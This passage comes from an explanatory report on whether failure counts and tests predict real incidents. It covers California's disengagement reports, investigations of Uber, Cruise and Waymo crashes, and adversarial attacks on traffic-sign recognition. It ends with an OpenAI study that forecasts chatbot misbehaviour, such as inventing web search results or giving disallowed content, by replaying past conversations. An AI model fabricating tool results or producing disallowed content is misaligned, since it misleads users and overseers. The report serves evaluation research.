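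Jia and colleagues describe the defended and standard versions as comparable on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a general loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But they didn't calculate effective robustness, which would have shown how much of the difference remained after correcting for ordinary accuracy. SigLIP2, a family of models trained with a different method and different data, did best overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may be the reason, but they didn't test this separately.

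These studies measure how often models misclassify images that researchers selected, not how often incidents occur in the field. They also lack the records of exposure, safeguards and harm needed to forecast incidents. Even the near-perfect correlation between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 is only between error rates on two sets of labelled photographs.

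## Whether disengagements predict crashes of automated vehicles

Unlike image recognition, automated driving has years of public records of both failures on real roads and crashes. California began collecting both in 2014, when companies were testing automated cars with a safety driver, a trained person behind the wheel who can take over. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during such a test. Companies had to report their disengagements every year for more than a decade. Nearly all disengagements arose in ordinary traffic without anyone trying to cause them. If counting natural-condition failures is enough to forecast incidents, companies with more disengagements per mile should also have had more crashes per mile.

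### Who decided what counted

California required companies to report a disengagement, or switch to manual driving, only if the system detected a failure in its own technology or the driver had to take control immediately for safety. Waymo (2016) wrote in its annual report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its cars had many thousands of disengagements a year, most of them routine, and it reported 124. Its drivers took over whenever they had any doubt, and its engineers replayed these takeovers in a simulator to decide which ones mattered for safety.

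Other companies counted disengagements differently. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety guidance written for Britain's defence laboratory, note that some left out takeovers they considered unnecessary. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) reports that Bosch and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise classed all of their early disengagements as planned tests. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the duty to report disengagements applied only to cars on a testing permit. Once a company had a permit for commercial service, it no longer had to report them for the cars in that service.

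The reports also combined two kinds of disengagement. In a system-initiated disengagement, the car detects a fault, such as a loss of communication between its main and backup computers, and hands over control. In a driver-initiated one, the driver takes over because they dislike what the car or another road user is doing. If the car misreads a scene and doesn't detect the error, a disengagement will occur only if the driver notices and takes over.

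Failures detected by the car and takeovers by the driver can change at very different speeds. Waymo reported that its overall disengagement rate fell by 75% in a year, from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles. Failures that the car detected fell by 89%, from 0.64 to 0.07, but takeovers by drivers fell by only 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13. About 95% of the improvement therefore came from faults that the cars could already detect.

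The share of disengagements started by test drivers also varied between samples. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, counted about 39,000 disengagements, mostly from 2019 to 2022, and found that test drivers had started 77% of them. The share was 25% in an earlier study cited by Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*.

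A system-initiated disengagement can cause a crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car switched off its automated driving and hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. Federal investigators attributed the shutdown to a diagnostic check that could wrongly flag a harmless rounding error as a mismatch in the car's location.

### How many crashes involved a disengagement

Song and colleagues attribute two figures to Banerjee and colleagues' study of data from 2014 to 2016: 23% of crashes involved a disengagement, but only 0.8% of disengagements led to a crash. These figures are inconsistent. Banerjee and colleagues counted 42 crashes and 5,328 disengagements. If 23% of the crashes, or about 10, involved a disengagement, then only about 0.2% of disengagements led to a crash. The 0.8% is all 42 crashes divided by all the disengagements, as if every crash had followed a disengagement.

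Individual crash reports give a better estimate of how often a disengagement precedes a crash. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) describes 26 crashes up to March 2017. In six of them (23%), the driver had taken over before the impact. Companies reported 5,326 disengagements over nearly the same period, so about one in 890 came before a crash. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a higher average from another study, one crash per 178 disengagements, but that ratio alone doesn't show how many crashes followed a disengagement.

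Song and colleagues examined 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or shortly before, and found a disengagement in 24%. In the rest, nobody took over and the system didn't hand over control. Rear-end collisions made up 62% of the crashes, and in the most typical sequence, the automated car stopped and a collision followed. The safety driver of a stopped car has little reason to take over, and little time to do so if another car is about to hit it from behind. Even if every disengagement were reported, the count would miss many crashes of this kind.

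When one of these crashes involved a disengagement, the collision was the next event 68% of the time. The sample contained only crashes, so this figure doesn't show how often disengagements lead to crashes. It may mean that drivers often took over too late to help. In one case that Banerjee and colleagues describe, a Waymo prototype decided to yield to a pedestrian but didn't stop. The driver took over as a precaution and had little choice but to brake, and a car changing lanes behind the prototype hit it.

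Safety drivers are there to prevent crashes, so a failure that would have caused a crash may appear in the records only as a disengagement. The rarity of crashes after disengagements therefore doesn't show that the underlying failures were harmless.

### What would have happened without the driver

Waymo has tried to estimate how many crashes its safety drivers prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019. For each disengagement, Waymo took the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the switch and simulated what the software version running at the time would have done over the next few seconds.

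They then checked whether the simulated car ran into the recorded path of anyone else on the road. If it did, they had to simulate how the other person would have reacted. Suppose the software would have slowed down for a pedestrian near a crossing, but the driver saw that the pedestrian wasn't going to cross, took over and kept going. The car behind had no need to brake, so replaying its recorded path could show it hitting the simulated car, a collision its driver would easily have avoided.

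More than 99.9% of the disengagements ended without contact in the simulation. Of the other 29, all but two ended in a contact that the driver had prevented, and two ended in a harder contact than the one that really occurred. By contrast, Bloomfield and colleagues report that about one in five manual disengagements ended in a collision in Waymo's simulations.

The two results can both be right because they use different definitions of a disengagement. The one-in-five figure covers only the driver takeovers that the company reported to the state after excluding routine ones. Schwall and colleagues included every switch to manual driving, which implies at least 29,000 disengagements. Someone who knew the number of disengagements but not the company's definition could misjudge the number of prevented crashes by a factor of 200.

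The simulations also changed the picture of what kind of crash to expect:

| Contacts in Schwall and colleagues' study | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing cars, pedestrians and cyclists, all at low speed | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |
| Severe enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle | 3 | 5 |

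The replayed disengagements added information for predicting the kind and severity of crashes that was missing from the crash reports. The actual crashes alone would have suggested that the main danger was another car running into the back of a Waymo, because drivers had prevented nearly all the collisions with crossing or turning vehicles. The prevented collisions included the most severe one in the study, in which an oncoming car turned left across the Waymo's path.

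One of the 47 contacts may have been an adversarial failure. A driver swerved in front of a Waymo and braked hard although the road ahead was clear. Schwall and colleagues call this "consistent with antagonistic motive". In the simulation, the Waymo touched the other car at 1 mph.

These simulated results all depend on Waymo's own models of human behaviour, which gave each person one fixed reaction, although real people vary. Schwall and colleagues describe such simulations as informative but not definitive, and they didn't test whether the simulated contacts predicted later crashes. Their data also include one collision in 65,000 driverless miles. At the rate from the supervised miles, we would expect about half a contact over that distance, so one is unsurprising. They had also extended the driverless period to include that collision, so the driverless data can't be used to estimate a rate.

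### Waymo and Cruise

A measure that can't predict the number of crashes might still rank companies correctly. Bigelow (2018), in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, compared the two companies that drove the most in California between December 2016 and November 2017:

| | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in automated mode | 352,545 | 131,676 |
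| Reported disengagements | 63 | 105 |
| Crashes | 4 | 21 |
| Miles per disengagement | 5,596 | 1,254 |
| Miles per crash | 88,136 | 6,270 |

Over the whole year, Cruise had 4.5 times as many disengagements per mile as Waymo and 14 times as many crashes, so disengagements ranked the two companies correctly but understated the difference. But Cruise's rate improved from one disengagement every 395 miles in the first three months to one every 5,224 in the last three, almost level with Waymo's rate for the year. Its cars were still crashing regularly as the rate improved. In both September and October, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements, which can happen because most crashes don't involve a disengagement.

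Cruise partly blamed traffic in San Francisco, where it had driven more than 125,000 of its miles. This could explain much of the difference in crashes. But if the city was so much harder to drive in, the disengagement rate should have reflected that too, and by the end of the year it barely did.

Later figures show a similar mismatch. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), Waymo and Cruise each had about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles in the two years from December 2017. Song and colleagues calculated that Waymo had 15 crashes per million miles from 2015 to 2019, and Cruise had 67. The periods only partly overlap, so the comparison is rough, but Cruise's crash rate seems to have been more than four times Waymo's even though their disengagement rates were similar.

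One earlier result appears to show the opposite. Banerjee and colleagues found that Cruise did 238 times worse than Waymo in disengagements per mile and 214 times worse in crashes per mile, which looks like close agreement. However, the DMV had removed details that identified the cars from some crash reports, so the researchers couldn't calculate a crash rate for each car. They used this formula instead:

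crashes per mile = disengagements per mile ÷ disengagements per crash

Waymo had 18 disengagements per crash and Cruise had 20, so dividing by these numbers barely changed the ratio between the companies. The agreement comes largely from the formula. Dividing each company's crashes by its miles, using the same study's totals, gives Cruise a crash rate about 59 times Waymo's.

Disengagements can forecast the number of crashes only if the number of disengagements per crash stays roughly constant. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, it ranged from 18 for Waymo to 572 for the parts maker Delphi, which had only one crash. In Bigelow's figures, it was about 16 for Waymo and 5 for Cruise.

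Combining the companies' data makes disengagements an even worse predictor of crashes. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz reported 1,440 of California's 2,304 disengagements that year, although they drove only 0.5% of the miles and had no crashes. Bosch's rate was high because of what it chose to test. The company said it was deliberately testing unusual situations with systems it had no near-term plans to sell.

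### How a falling rate can hide rising danger

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the disengagement rate does not measure safety, because it depends on the driver as well as the software. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily because they are nervous or the ride is uncomfortable. They also miss dangerous situations that end safely by luck, which the disengagement rate doesn't count.

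These errors wouldn't matter much for comparisons over time if they stayed constant, but Zhao and colleagues expect them to change as the software improves. A driver who has watched a car behave well for months may pay less attention, and may be slower to believe that it is about to make a mistake. An invented example shows what this could do to the reported rate:

| Invented figures, per million miles | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
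|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Driver takes over in time | 95 | 40 | 120 |
| Driver misses the danger | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 305 | 160 | 80 |
| Reported disengagements | 400 | 200 | 200 |

Versions 2 and 3 of the software both have half the disengagement rate of version 1. Version 2 gets into half as many dangerous situations as version 1, but the driver misses one in five of them instead of one in 20, so the road test becomes riskier. Version 3 is less safe than version 1 in every respect, and its reported disengagement rate is lower only because the driver trusts it more. If the company removed the driver, version 3 would get into three times as many dangerous situations as version 2, even though their disengagement rates are the same.

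Some evidence suggests that drivers do become less alert. Banerjee and colleagues found that drivers reacted more slowly as the cars' total mileage grew, but the correlations were weak: 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. California also defined reaction time as starting when the car alerts the driver to a failure, so the figures don't show how well drivers notice dangers the car has missed, which matters more for Zhao and colleagues' argument.

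Zhao and colleagues also warn against assuming that a downward trend in disengagements will continue. They fitted forecasting models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests. But one bad software update can make a car more dangerous after years of improvement, and the forecast won't reflect the change until failures start to occur. They add that judging companies by their disengagement rate rewards them for lowering it, whether or not their cars become safer. A company could lower the rate by telling its drivers to intervene less.

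### What California counts now

On April 28, 2026, California adopted new rules that ended disengagement reporting. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the California DMV wrote that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV cites no study, and some commenters on the draft rules had asked for the change, partly to reduce their paperwork, so this statement isn't independent evidence against the metric. The DMV also describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine ones, but Waymo had quoted the DMV as saying that it chose a narrower definition to exclude routine disengagements. If the regulator described the rule in two ways, companies probably weren't all counting the same thing.

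Companies must now report three other kinds of event, which the California Assembly Transportation Committee describes:

- System failures, in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
- Immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, either on the spot or remotely.
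- Hard braking, in which a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

The first two apply to both test cars and cars in commercial service, but hard braking applies only to test cars. Companies must also report mileage and crashes under either kind of permit, which should make it easier to compare failures with crashes after a car enters service.

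Counting only takeovers caused by system failures excludes many unnecessary ones, but it may also exclude some of the most informative. In four of Schwall and colleagues' simulated collisions, a Waymo was about to turn right when another car tried to pass it on the right. The safety driver took over, but the software would have turned into the other car's path. Nothing had malfunctioned, so a company could reasonably leave such a takeover out of its reports. The measure also depends on a test driver taking over, so it can't be applied to cars without one.

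Companies have less room for judgement in counting hard braking because a numerical threshold defines it. Hard braking is also plausibly linked to the most common kind of crash, since a car that brakes unnecessarily is more likely to be hit from behind. Federal regulators investigated Cruise over unnecessary hard braking and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. But the count also includes necessary hard braking, such as when a car avoids hitting a child. The 35 mph limit excludes many city streets, even though all the crashes in Banerjee and colleagues' data happened at low speed near urban intersections.

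Immobilisations include both natural-condition and adversarial failures. The California Assembly Transportation Committee cites a power cut in December 2025 that disabled traffic signals and left Waymos stopped in San Francisco's streets, and activists who put cones on cars in 2023. Companies must report how long a car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but the committee's list of required details doesn't include whether somebody stopped the car on purpose. Without that detail, a rise in the total could reflect either worse software or more people deliberately stopping cars.

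### Near misses and the missing answers

Hard braking and simulated contacts are both counted as near misses, events that could have become crashes. Zhao and colleagues think near misses can reveal flaws before anyone gets hurt, and many disengagements are near misses. It is still uncertain whether near misses predict crashes better than the raw disengagement rate does. California's new counts are too recent to compare with later crashes, and Schwall and colleagues didn't make that comparison for their simulations. Ranking systems by near misses can also give the wrong order. In the simulated highway tests of 2021, the driving model that came closer to collisions crashed less often.

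Disengagement rates fail to predict crashes mostly because of how disengagements are counted. The hospital in the earlier example could estimate its model's error rate because it checked every scan in a random sample. California's companies drove in real traffic, but for most disengagements the public never learned whether the car would have crashed. Companies also set their own standards for what counted as a disengagement, and they didn't have to record dangers that neither the car nor the driver noticed. Waymo's simulations used the same drives and come closer to showing which disengagements would have ended in a crash.

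Even with better counting, companies' rates would need adjusting before anyone could compare them, because the companies drive on different roads. The worst crashes would also still be too rare to count. None of the 47 actual or simulated contacts in Waymo's 6.1 million miles was likely to cause a severe injury. By the same arithmetic as for rare chatbot answers, this shows with 95% confidence only that contacts likely to cause such an injury happen less than about once every 2 million miles.

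## What has caused incidents with driverless cars

Investigators' findings and recall reports describe what happened on the road and how the software responded, so they help explain why a car crashed, which a disengagement count doesn't. They also help establish whether anyone caused a failure on purpose and whether a test before release could have revealed it. They cover few events, mostly alarming ones, so they can't be used to estimate how often cars fail.

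### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with one safety driver on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

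The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, the car could have stopped in about 3.5 seconds. But the software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again and later a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving across the road. It mostly predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

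The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. After the delay, the software was still not allowed to brake hard, because doing so could no longer prevent the crash, only soften it. Uber had also turned off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was looking down towards the phone on which she was streaming a television show.

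The Uber crash involved no attacker, and the situation was ordinary. Uber's safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber staged such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies, but it did so to train the drivers. After the crash, it changed the software and simulated the same encounter. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Such a test was therefore feasible, although by then Uber knew exactly which situation to test.

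Crash records listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on this stretch of road in ten years, so testers would not have identified it from those records. People did walk there, and the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day that June, though a nearby concert may have inflated the number.

The human safeguard also failed in an ordinary way. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its rule against using phones, even though it seldom checked the videos. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works. Testing the software alone would have missed this part of the risk.

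### The Cruise dragging

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. According to the recall report that Cruise filed that November, the car's software mistook the collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so it did, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet. The dragging probably injured her further, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of driverless crashes.

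Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, so this behavior would probably have passed a test of typical collisions. Cruise estimated that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a random sample of driving would need to cover 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of including one.

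This was a natural-condition failure, but it supports the case for worst-case tests. In a simulator, a tester could have varied where people end up after a collision and checked whether the car ever moved with someone beneath it. The tester would still have needed to think of testing what the car does after a crash, as well as whether it avoids one.

Rare crashes can also have large consequences. Teoh and colleagues write that the Tempe and San Francisco crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes.

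### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. In September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo with no safety driver stopped on a side street next to such a bus, then drove around its front while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week.

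Waymo gave its explanation in a recall report that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating why its cars were passing more school buses.

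Stopped school buses are common, so testers don't need to search for unusual inputs to find one. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault, or about one per 1.2 million miles at 2 million miles a week. At that rate, a tester driving at random would have needed about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of getting a citation. Police and bus cameras don't catch every violation, so the distance needed to observe one was probably shorter. A test that repeatedly placed the car near stopped buses would have needed far less driving than a random sample. Developers would also have had to repeat the test for each release, because the feature had not caused this behaviour until another part of the software changed.

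Waymo installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. By 10 December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, had written to ask whether Waymo would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo recalled the software on 10 December and reported no collisions from the fault.

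Austin's schools lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test in early December, but afterwards recorded two or three more cases of its driverless cars illegally passing school buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The total had reached 24 by mid-January. The test used real buses, but a parking lot doesn't reproduce traffic, and four hours is a short time to observe a failure that occurs in only some encounters.

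One of the later violations had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students, then sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop. The assistant was meant as a safeguard but overrode a correct response. A simulation that assumed the assistant would always answer correctly would have missed this failure.

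In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a software fix for their behaviour around school buses had been adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

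The fix may have reduced the violations even if most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query opened 50 weeks later. If NHTSA's count covered that whole period and the weekly rate never changed, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If only 60% did, the weekly rate would have fallen by almost three quarters, and the rate per mile would have fallen further if mileage grew. But the violations clearly continued after the fix. The early ones correctly predicted what kind of incident would come next, and Waymo still failed to prevent it.

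### Closed roads and flooded roads

Waymo also had trouble fixing how its cars behave around roadworks. The recall for the construction-zone failures described earlier covers 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). One Waymo drove past a ramp closure into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

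Waymo gave two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the zone. The company updated its cars in June to recognise these zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them, but it had to recall the cars again in November.

Twelve of the 13 events took place on two days. Copies of the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same kind of closure, so natural-condition failures can cluster, much as attacks do when one exploit works on every copy. A tester who knows the average rate could still be surprised by the number of incidents in one night.

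Testers could have found these failures without an attacker, because road agencies routinely close ramps and lanes and had planned some of these closures in advance. But a sample of ordinary driving would help only if it included enough closures with different arrangements of signs and cones, since a car that handles a closed ramp may still drive into a closed lane.

A recognition test alone would not be enough either, because cars have detected something in the road and still responded unsafely. In April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it anyway. Waymo then kept its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent repair. The Uber car had also detected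 the woman in Tempe, and the Waymos in the school-bus recall had slowed or stopped for the bus before driving on.

### Attacks on what the car sees

Researchers have shown many times that altering a road sign can make a recognition model misread or miss it. But a driverless car processes many images of a sign as it approaches, and other software decides when to brake. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a full driving system against representative published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector, and none of the attacks made the car break a traffic rule.

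These attacks failed because they were optimised for signs at sizes that didn't match what a camera sees during a real approach, and because they didn't account for how the vehicle moves or how the rest of the driving system works. For instance, an attack that hides the sign only at close range may come too late, because the car has already started to brake. When Wang and colleagues designed an attack that accounted for the whole system, the rate of traffic violations rose sharply. The earlier failures show that a high success rate against a recognition model can greatly overstate the danger from that particular attack, but they don't prove that driving systems are secure.

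*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ningfei Wang et al., 2025) tested published attacks against sign-recognition systems in commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one system, but they didn't carry over well to others, so the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it. Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures of a stop sign, and an attack has a 95% chance of hiding the sign in each picture, independently of the others. A system without memory would miss the sign in nearly every picture. If a system remembers the sign after one detection, the attack succeeds only if it hides the sign in all 30 pictures, and the chance of that is about 21%. Memory helps an attack that creates a false sign. If the false sign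 has only a 5% chance of fooling the system in each picture, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 is about 79%. A single robustness score for the recognition model would therefore be misleading about both attacks.

These success rates are for commercial driver-assistance features and may not apply to robotaxis such as Waymo's, which have more sensors and use detailed maps. There also seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone making a driverless car fail in traffic with a computed alteration to a sign or road. Apruzzese and colleagues found none in their search of reported incidents, and none of the official findings above involves one.

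### Cones and other crude interference

People do interfere with driverless cars on purpose, but by simpler means. Activists in San Francisco put cones on the cars' hoods, and a man in Denver boxes in Waymos with cones. Both tactics work because the cars stop for cones, and neither requires access to the software or any computation.

A test with an ordinary cone in an odd place would have predicted this, though a perturbation test would not have. As with the fallen stop sign, testers would not have needed to imagine an attacker, since wind or a careless road crew could also leave a cone there.

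The harms differ, though. Cones usually leave a car stuck, which blocks traffic and could delay an ambulance, while the failures in the recalls involved cars that kept moving when they should have stopped. Fixing one problem could worsen the other, because a car that gives more weight to cones should be less likely to drive into a construction zone but might be easier to trap. Developers might avoid this trade-off by having the car check for other evidence of a closure, such as signs, maps and road workers. Testing for only one of these failures would miss a change that reduced it by increasing the other.

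### How often driverless cars crash

None of these cases shows whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people do. Teoh and colleagues compared the two using crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified, including doubtful ones. For Waymo's cars with no driver on board, they then calculated a rate per mile and compared it with police-reported crashes in the same areas, leaving out freeways:

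| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower (margin of error 60% to 75%), based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, so it isn't evidence that the cars are worse there. These rates also can't be compared with the 15 crashes per million miles that Song and colleagues calculated for Waymo's earlier test cars, because California also required companies to report minor contacts.

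The comparison has other weaknesses. Judgements about which crashes people would report are subjective. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and Teoh and colleagues couldn't adjust for this because they had no mileage for different speed limits. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, but almost half of its cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate doesn't mean that the cars drive as well as a careful person.

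Waymo's cars were the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes, and possibly to another five. In the other 54, something else, often another driver, was the main cause. Even a perfect test of the car's own mistakes would therefore predict only a small part of its crash rate. The rest depends largely on the traffic around it and how well it avoids other people's errors. Teoh and colleagues didn't record whether anyone had provoked a crash on purpose, so their figures can't be used to separate natural from adversarial causes.

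Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage, so their crash rates couldn't be calculated. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported to the police, but without comparable mileage, that number doesn't show whether its cars crashed more or less often than Waymo's.

A low crash rate is compatible with all of Waymo's recalls. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash, and the construction-zone failures happened on freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet operate during the study. The 24 violations in Austin also don't prove that Waymos are worse than human drivers around school buses. The school district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, and a fair comparison requires knowing how often each group encounters a stopped bus.

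The study's data are also too limited to determine how often driverless cars kill people. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same areas would average only about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

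## Whether tests forecast how often language models misbehave

After most of California's disengagements, nobody learned what the car would have done without the driver. A chatbot's developer can learn more by having a new model answer messages from past conversations and judging the replies by the same standard before and after release. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI in a June 2026 study, and also checked how well the company's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused failures before, predicted the same outcomes. The study seems to be the most direct comparison so far between a sample of ordinary use and a test built from hard cases.

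### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace one model, GPT-5.2, with another, GPT-5.4. The forecast takes five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
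4. Another model grades each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
5. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study's 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations came from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The oldest model served only as a starting point, so the researchers made 60 forecasts, one per category for each of the other three releases.

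The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, and the other 40 were retrospective. The researchers registered a first set of blind forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April. By then people were already using GPT-5.4, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### More common or less common

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with the new model. For disallowed content, the researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts.

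The success rates given earlier, 92% for the simulation and 54% for the prompts, cover only the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them and the prompts in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores were tied at zero and didn't indicate whether the real rate would rise or fall. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven. The ties are still a weakness of the prompts, because a set of hard prompts stops being informative once every model passes it.

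In the other 14 cases, where the rate changed less, the prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16. These totals are a fairer guide to what a developer could expect, because it doesn't know before a release which rates will change a lot.

Scores on the test prompts sometimes predicted the wrong direction of change, even when the models' scores clearly differed. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use such failures fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. The prompts cover cases where earlier models went wrong, so a new model can do worse on them while doing better on the far larger number of ordinary cases.

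### How close the rates were

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted and actual rates across all 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7 in 100,000 if the real rate were 10 in 100,000.

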